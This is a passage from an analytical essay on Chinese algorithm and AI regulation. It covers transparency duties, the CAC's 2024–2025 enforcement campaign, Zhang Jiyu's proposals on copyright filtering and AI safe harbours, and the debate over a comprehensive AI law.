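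The scheme varies how compulsory the duties are according to what companies can do, and it would fix the weakest part of the current rules, the small penalties for failing to give notice. It also fits what An saw on the CAC's filing website in 2022, where the fields for the model and its training data were marked optional, although Sheehan and Du had described dataset disclosure as compulsory.

Others take positions between the two. In *算法透明的困境及规制路径研究* (on the difficulties of algorithmic transparency), Cui Dong and Xia Yupei (2024) consider complete transparency unrealistic and unreasonable but see value in limited disclosure suited to the setting. Xu and Cheng would keep transparency duties and add public education in how algorithms work. No clear statement by Zhang Jiyu on the dispute has been found, and the CAC commentary of March 2022 cannot be treated as Zhang's view until its authorship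 is confirmed.

### What users knew and wanted before the rules

Xu and Cheng surveyed public opinion on algorithms in December 2021, three months before the Provisions took effect. They sent 15 million questionnaires through the payment app Alipay and an online survey platform, and received 6,941 valid replies. Two-thirds of the respondents were men. Xu and Cheng argue that the low response rate does not by itself bias the results, since they wanted people with real experience of algorithms. But people with strong feelings about algorithms may have been more likely to answer, so the percentages are only a rough guide to the views of Chinese internet users as a whole.

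About 56% of respondents had little or no idea whether companies were using algorithms on them, and 65% did not know what the algorithms were for. While 54% wanted a simple explanation and 38% a detailed one, only 7% thought companies owed none. When they disputed a result, such as a credit score, 76% wanted a human to check it. The PIPL doesn't expressly promise a human review, though it lets people refuse a purely automated decision.

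Of the respondents, 78% believed they had been shown different prices for the same thing. Users can rarely see what others pay or why, so this figure measures suspicion. Their views on fairness depended on the reason for the difference. About 69% accepted or were neutral about lower prices for members, while 44% objected to prices based on income and 30% approved of them. These answers show no shared public sense of what is "unreasonable" that a regulator could rely on.

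The answers also suggest that individual complaints are a weak basis for enforcement. Faced with differential pricing, 55% of respondents said they would use the service less or stop, but only 14% would complain or expose the company. Just 8% had read any of the relevant rules. The survey cannot show whether the Provisions changed any of this.

### Enforcement since late 2024

The largest effort to enforce these duties began in November 2024. The law firm Guantao dates the notice to 12 November and lists the four departments behind it, the same four that issued the Provisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Announced CAC special action of clear and bright governance of typical algorithm* gives 24 November as the date of the announcement. The campaign ran until 14 February 2025 and had five targets:

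- feeds that keep showing users the same kind of material;
- manipulated trending lists;
- algorithms that harm delivery riders and other platform workers;
- price discrimination against existing customers;
- poor services for minors and older people.

Companies had to check themselves against an official list. Guantao says the list for feeds covered users' choice of interests, the management of tags, measures against addiction and rights over personal information. This turned the broad wording of Article 17 into points an inspector could test. Investors appear to have expected some cost to the companies. Fortune (2024) reported that Meituan's shares fell 3% and JD.com's 2.8% on the Monday after the announcement, although Alibaba's rose.

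Several platforms then disclosed more. Wang Xiaowei (2025), in *平台算法从"黑箱"走向透明* (on platform algorithms moving from "black box" to transparency), reports that Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, described its recommendation algorithm publicly for the first time in April 2025. Weibo added short labels explaining the terms on its trending list. Meituan announced eight changes, including measures against rider fatigue and disclosure of how it allocates orders. It also promised to phase out pay deductions for late deliveries by the end of the year, which matters most for fairness because it concerns what riders earn. But these are the companies' own accounts of their plans, and they don't establish that riders' pay or hours improved.

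The official record contains more about content. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China announced measures following special action* classes the findings and measures the CAC published on 22 May 2025 as content moderation. *今天,我们需要什么样的互联网算法* (Li Zhengwei and colleagues, 2025), on what kind of internet algorithms China needs, reports that Weibo's chief executive offered a different measure of success at a March 2025 forum organised by the CAC's parent body. He said that topics hosted by media organisations in the top ten of Weibo's trending list had risen 90% in the second half of 2024. The increase serves the duty to promote mainstream values, but it gives users no better explanation of why a topic is trending.

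The case against Toutiao in September 2025, for showing unsuitable material on its main trending list, was similar. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully investigated and dealt with the case* (2025) reports that the CAC had its Beijing office summon the company, issue a warning, order corrections and punish the staff responsible.

MLex's *China's cyberspace regulator details expansive 2025 internet-enforcement drive* (2026) reports that local CAC offices nationwide summoned 5,811 websites and platforms in 2025, issued 1,646 warnings and fined 521 operators. These totals combine content, data security and personal information cases and do not count algorithm cases separately, so they don't show how many companies the CAC penalised for unfair pricing or for failing to explain an automated decision.

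These administrative records also do not show how courts applied Article 24 or the pricing ban in 2025 and 2026. Users had tried litigation earlier. An mentions a Nanjing lawyer who sued the shopping platform Pinduoduo to make it disclose the algorithm behind a promotion called "砍一刀" ("cut the price"). A court heard the case in January 2022. Wang's 2024 article still listed stronger public and private enforcement among the reforms China needed.

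## How does Zhang think algorithm regulation should develop?

Zhang Jiyu's proposals begin with copyright, the first field in which platforms relied on algorithms to enforce a law. A later article extends the proposals to artificial intelligence as a whole.

### From takedown to screening

Copyright law long treated online platforms as passive carriers of other people's material. Under the "safe harbour" that the United States enacted in 1998 and China adopted in 2006, a platform isn't liable for a user's infringing upload if it didn't know of the infringement and removes the upload once the copyright holder gives notice. This leaves copyright holders to find infringing uploads themselves.

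Zhang's 2022 article describes a worldwide shift from this arrangement towards checking material before it appears. Platforms chose to use software that detects infringement, courts imposed heavier liability on them, and legislators adopted new principles. With YouTube's Content ID, for example, a copyright holder supplies a reference copy, the software compares uploads with a digital fingerprint of it, and the holder decides whether to block a matching video or collect its advertising income. The European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable unless, among other things, they make their best efforts to keep out works that copyright holders have identified.

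Zhang regards algorithmic enforcement as essential but thinks regulation should go further than a duty to filter. Such a duty defines a platform's obligations to copyright holders, while Zhang wants a mechanism that also balances the interests of platforms and their users. Software can measure how closely two files match, but it is much worse at judging whether a reviewer was entitled to quote 40 seconds of a film.

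Jiao Heping (2023), in *算法私人执法对版权公共领域的侵蚀及其应对* (on how private enforcement by algorithm erodes the public domain), argues that automated enforcement leaves users less room for personal use and scientific research, blocks legitimate quotation, and makes the right to contest a notice largely worthless. Jiao attributes this partly to the difficulty of deciding what infringes copyright and partly to people who abuse the system for gain.

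Zhang proposes four principles for copyright rules:

- Information should flow lawfully and efficiently.
- The law should balance algorithmic power, public power and private rights.
- Regulation should support the sharing economy and the new gig economy.
- Governance should follow the formula of "co-construction, co-governance and sharing".

The second principle is the most useful for algorithm regulation in general. Under this principle, a platform's control over its software is a form of power that needs limits, even though the platform is a private company. The state is also a power to be balanced, an idea that rarely appears in official accounts of co-governance.

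### Certificates, panels and a higher duty of care

One of Zhang's remedies is a more credible system for certifying whether a work is in copyright and who owns it. The article discusses using blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, for this. A filter acts on claims of ownership, so a false claimant can block a lawful video or take its income. Reliable certificates would make this harder. But a blockchain entry proves only that somebody registered a file at a certain time, not that they created it. Even a perfect record of ownership would not settle whether the film reviewer's quotation was lawful.

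Zhang's other remedy, online panels to resolve disputes, could settle that question. They would be an online version of the collegiate panels in Chinese courts, where a group hears a case together. The difficulty is that there could be too many cases for the panels to hear. If a platform screens ten million uploads a day and wrongly blocks one in a thousand, it makes 10,000 mistakes a day. If only 5% of those users object, the panels have 500 new cases every day. They could work only as the last stage of a process that corrects most errors earlier. Jiao's proposals would help. Designers would build lawful uses into the algorithm, people would review special cases, and anyone who sent malicious notices would pay punitive damages.

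By 2025 Zhang wanted platforms that recommend content to take on more responsibility. In litigation between the video company iQiyi and ByteDance, Chinese courts had already held that a company whose algorithm promotes material owes a stricter duty of care than one that only stores it. Zhang and Wang support this stricter duty under specific conditions. They would replace the principle that technology is neutral with one they call "digital for good", under which platforms help prevent infringement.

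They would decide whether a platform has taken enough care by weighing the damage from infringement, its probability, the cost of preventing it and the protective measures already in place, judged against the technology available in the industry. Three of these factors also appear in a formula that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under that formula, a person is negligent if a precaution would have cost less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size (B < P × L).

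Some invented figures show how the test would work. If a clip from a current hit series has a 20% chance of infringing and would cause a loss of 3,000 yuan, the expected loss is 600 yuan, so a check costing one yuan is worthwhile. If an obscure song has a 0.01% chance of infringing and would cause a loss of 500 yuan, the expected loss is 0.05 yuan, and the same check costs 20 times as much as it saves. So a platform would have to screen for the series but not for every work.

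Zhang and Wang's position lies between those of other Chinese scholars. Xiong Qi has questioned whether algorithmic recommendation justifies a higher duty at all, while Chu Meng and Ren Anqi would require personalised services to filter out infringing material in advance where there is a risk of infringement. Zhang and Wang pair their position with effective notification, an efficient appeal and a right to ask the platform to restore content. These safeguards matter because losses to copyright holders are easier to count under the test than losses to users. A platform that fears liability will block doubtful clips unless it also faces consequences for wrongful blocking.

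### Enabling AI governance

Zhang's broadest proposal is in *赋能型人工智能治理的理念确立与机制构建* (2024), a paper in *China Legal Science* (中国法学) on the concept and mechanisms of "enabling AI governance". Zhang argues that the first task of governance is to increase society's capacity to develop safe and trustworthy AI. The journal's record lists Zhang Jiyu of Renmin University as the sole author, whereas the authorship of the regulator's March 2022 commentary is not firmly established.

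The diagnosis is that this capacity is lacking almost everywhere: in technical innovation, risk prevention, companies' self-governance, government regulation, public supervision and international cooperation. Zhang's answer is human-centred and oriented towards development, and has five mechanisms, all under the rule of law:

- legal rules joined to technical tools;
- co-governance, in which the different parties communicate and work together;
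- a safe harbour suited to AI;
- dynamic supervision, which responds quickly and rewards good development;
- social protection, including AI safety insurance.

The record of algorithm filing supports part of the diagnosis, since more rules would not have helped officials understand ByteDance's algorithms or keep up with large-model filings. But a lack of capacity does not explain everything that has gone wrong. The companies that made their opt-out switches hard to find in 2022 had skilled designers but no reason to make the switches obvious. Training and better tools will not change a company's behaviour where the bad practice is profitable.

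Jiang Xiaojuan (2025), in *分布式 AI治理* (on "distributed AI governance"), starts from a similar observation but reaches a different conclusion. Jiang argues that regulators understand complex uses of AI far less well than the organisations involved, that incentives to develop technology are much stronger than officials' incentives to govern it, and that central rules take too long to make. Jiang would therefore let groups with shared aims form their own compliance communities, using technical tools that let members trust one another. Reputation, competition and the views of other engineers would give companies reasons to join, and the state would deal with serious problems of safety, ethics and values. Zhang keeps law at the centre and tries to make every party, including the regulator, more capable. Jiang's plan would move faster in fields where companies care about their reputation, but it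 offers less to delivery riders or to customers who can't see how an app sets its prices.

A policy that puts development first also carries risks. Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) warns that China's lenient approach may give its AI companies a short-term advantage while regulation falls behind, which could lead to accidents or even disasters. She is criticizing Chinese policy, not Zhang Jiyu's article, and Zhang Jiyu could reply that enabling governance includes risk prevention and stronger regulators. That reply holds only if the state strengthens supervision as quickly as it grants relief from liability.

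### What would an AI safe harbour excuse?

The safe harbour in the 2024 article differs from the one in copyright law, which protects a platform because someone else chose and uploaded the material. A chatbot writes its own answers, and Lin and Guan (2025) argue in *From Safe Harbours to AI Harbours* that generative AI overturns the assumption of a passive intermediary. An AI company would have to earn protection through its own conduct.

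In the article's abstract, Zhang proposes the safe harbour only as a mechanism "suited to AI development", which could describe several kinds of immunity. The scholars' draft AI law of March 2024, by Zhang Linghan and colleagues, contains three kinds, which differ greatly in whom they protect and from what.

| Rule | Who qualifies | What it excuses | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright safe harbour | Platforms that remove infringing uploads on notice | Damages for users' infringement | Liability if the platform knew |
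| Draft AI law, Article 87 | AI services that act promptly on notice of a user's wrongdoing | Shared liability for the further damage | Liability if the provider knew or should have known |
| Draft AI law, Article 66 | Companies admitted to an official pilot scheme | Legal liability, to an unstated extent | Whatever the terms of the pilot leave in place |
| Draft AI law, Article 93 | Companies with a working compliance system that cooperate and accept penalties | Some or all administrative and criminal penalties, if the authorities agree | Compensation for victims |

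Article 87 applies the copyright rule to AI, with measures such as blocking prompts instead of removing files. MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* (2025) reports that an updated academic proposal would strengthen this type of protection for generative AI providers. Such a rule helps when a user misuses a model, but not when the model causes harm by itself.

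Other proposals go further. *算法产业促进与治理法(建议稿)* (2024), a scholars' draft of a law on the algorithm industry, includes exemptions for tolerated errors and for the limits of technology. The exemption for technical limits could become very broad, since a company might claim it for almost any false chatbot answer. Lin and Guan would instead tie immunity to duties that depend on a company's role. Suppliers of training data, for example, would have to disclose where the data came from. This is a better way to decide who should qualify, because it requires each company to control the part of the process it can see.

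Zhang's copyright work suggests a similar answer and can be reconciled with the 2024 proposal. Zhang described the decline of one safe harbour in 2022, proposed a new one for AI in 2024, and argued with Wang for heavier duties in 2025. These positions are consistent if the AI harbour protects companies that have taken proper care, rather than those that merely did not know. It would then offer more certainty than an ordinary duty of care, because a company could learn in advance which precautions were enough instead of waiting for a court to decide. Somebody would still have to verify the precautions. If companies certified themselves, as they do in algorithm filing, the harbour would protect those with good paperwork, whether or not they had taken proper care.

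A chatbot might tell an elderly user to take a dangerous dose of medicine even though its provider had carried out every test the law required. A safe harbour limited to fines would spare the provider a penalty but let the user sue, while one that also covered compensation would leave the user to bear the loss. The scholars' draft comes close to the second result for ordinary AI, because Article 85 makes a provider liable when it fails to meet its obligations. For "critical" AI, which includes systems with a major impact on people's lives, the provider must prove that it was not at fault. A victim may also have a separate claim if the product was defective.

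Insurance could fill some of the gap. Zhang places it among social protections, which suggests that it is meant to spread losses as well as discipline companies. Article 26 of the scholars' draft encourages but does not require companies to buy insurance. Article 44 lets the insurer inspect the company, recommend improvements in writing and, if the company neglects safety, ask for a higher premium or end the contract. Under Article 91, victims may claim directly from the insurer, and the wrongdoer pays any shortfall.

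Safe harbours can also conflict with insurance. Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is liable, so a harbour that removed liability could remove the victim's claim on the policy. Article 91 might avoid this, because it does not mention fault. Insurance for new AI products is also hard to price, because they have little history from which to estimate accident rates. If an insurer expects one ten-million-yuan accident per 10,000 policies, it needs 1,000 yuan from each to cover the loss, but if the true rate is one in 1,000, it needs 10,000 yuan.

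### Does co-governance restrain the state?

Zhang's principle of balance includes public power as well as algorithmic power, but the remedies in the copyright article deal mainly with platforms and copyright holders. Certificates and dispute panels help a user challenge a company, but they do little for a user whose post a company removed because the government required it.

That situation is common in China. The University of Cologne's *Making the private public* (2023) explains that laws, regulations and even "relevant state provisions" require platforms to monitor almost all online content, using filters and trained staff, and that platforms face penalties if they fail. Officials rely on the platforms because the platforms are better placed to find illegal material. The state and the platforms are therefore often on the same side of Zhang's balance, with the user on the other. *网络著作权算法私人执法的异化及其矫正*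 (2024), on the distortion of private copyright enforcement, likewise finds that public power has helped such enforcement expand. It still proposes using public power to restrain the companies, through reviews of algorithms and rights to an explanation and an appeal.

Policy documents also give the public a minor place. Liu Xiaoxiao and Yang Guoliang (2025) analysed plans, laws, standards and statements of principle from 2017 to 2024 in *中国人工智能治理政策的结构特征与优化路径* (on the structure of Chinese AI policy). They found that top-down design and binding law dominated, and they recommended bringing users into the core circle of governance. Their count of policy texts shows that officials had not given users a central role on paper, though it doesn't measure how much influence users have in practice.

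The scholars' draft restrains the state more than the 2021 Provisions do, but it does so by having one part of the state check another, not by sharing power. Article 69 allows government bodies to use AI decisions only as a reference when they take administrative action, and Article 70 sets the same limit for courts. If a government body breaks the law, under Article 84 its superior or the AI regulator orders corrections and disciplines the officials responsible. Article 13, on co-governance, puts the government in the lead, with society coordinating and the public participating.

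### The scholars' draft and Zhang's ideas

Akin Gump's *Scholar-Recommended AI Law Published For Consideration* (2024), a law firm's note, says other universities supported the work on the scholars' draft, but that doesn't show that Zhang Jiyu, who was not one of the drafters, took part. The draft also came out before Zhang's article on enabling governance. The draft's "inclusive and prudential supervision", co-governance and insurance overlap with Zhang's mechanisms, probably because Chinese legal scholars share many of these terms.

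The draft is more concrete on users' rights than Zhang's proposals and stronger than the Provisions. Article 6 makes transparency and explainability a duty, whereas the Provisions only encourage clear and explainable ranking rules. Article 33 requires providers to tell users about a product's limits and risks, its licence or filing, and their remedies. Article 35 keeps the rights to an explanation and to refuse a purely automated decision, extends them to organisations, and adds a right to have the decision made again with human involvement. Most respondents to Xu and Cheng's 2021 survey wanted this kind of human check.

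Article 5 is less of an advance. It bans "unreasonable differential treatment" by AI developers, providers and users but does not define "unreasonable", so the dispute over the two hotel prices would remain. The penalties would change more. In serious cases, Article 82 allows fines of up to 50 million yuan, which is 500 times the maximum under the Provisions, or 5% of the previous year's turnover. Fines that large would make the exemption in Article 93 very valuable to a company, so the quality of the compliance check would matter more.

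### Chinese AI legislation in late 2026

The government once expected to move faster. The State Council listed a comprehensive AI law in its 2023 legislative plan, and Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) reported that the council would submit a draft to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, that year. According to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, the legislature included AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but the authorities have published no official draft.

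Scholars still disagree about what such a law should contain. A rival model law, from a project led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, would create a dedicated AI regulator and require licences for high-risk activities. Its second version, of April 2024, would require licences for activities on a "negative list" and only registration for the rest. In *论人工智能立法的基本路径* (on the basic path for AI legislation), published in the same journal issue as Zhang's article, Lin Huanmin (2024) prefers to combine new legal rights with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under supervision. This resembles Zhang's dynamic supervision but gives individuals more rights they can enforce. *中國人工智能立法:從防風險到求適配* (2026), on moving AI law from preventing risk to finding a fit, notes that China has committed to drafting an AI law and warns against building it around a list of risks.

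There is also a case for waiting. Zhang Linghan, who helped write the 2024 scholars' draft, argued in *China Daily* in April 2026 that "small, fast and targeted" rules let governance keep up with technology, and described them as a transition to a fuller legal framework. But in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开* (on trustworthiness as the purpose of AI law), Wang Yi (2026) argues that rules scattered across many laws leave some matters uncovered and regulate others twice, and calls for a dedicated statute.

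Meanwhile, the legislature has amended the Cybersecurity Law. China Services Info's *Legal tools essential for AI regulation* reports that the revised law, in force since 1 January 2026, supports basic AI research, calls for better ethics rules and strengthens risk monitoring and safety oversight. These changes are close to Zhang's call for greater capacity, but they do not settle who would qualify for a safe harbour or who would compensate people harmed by an AI system.
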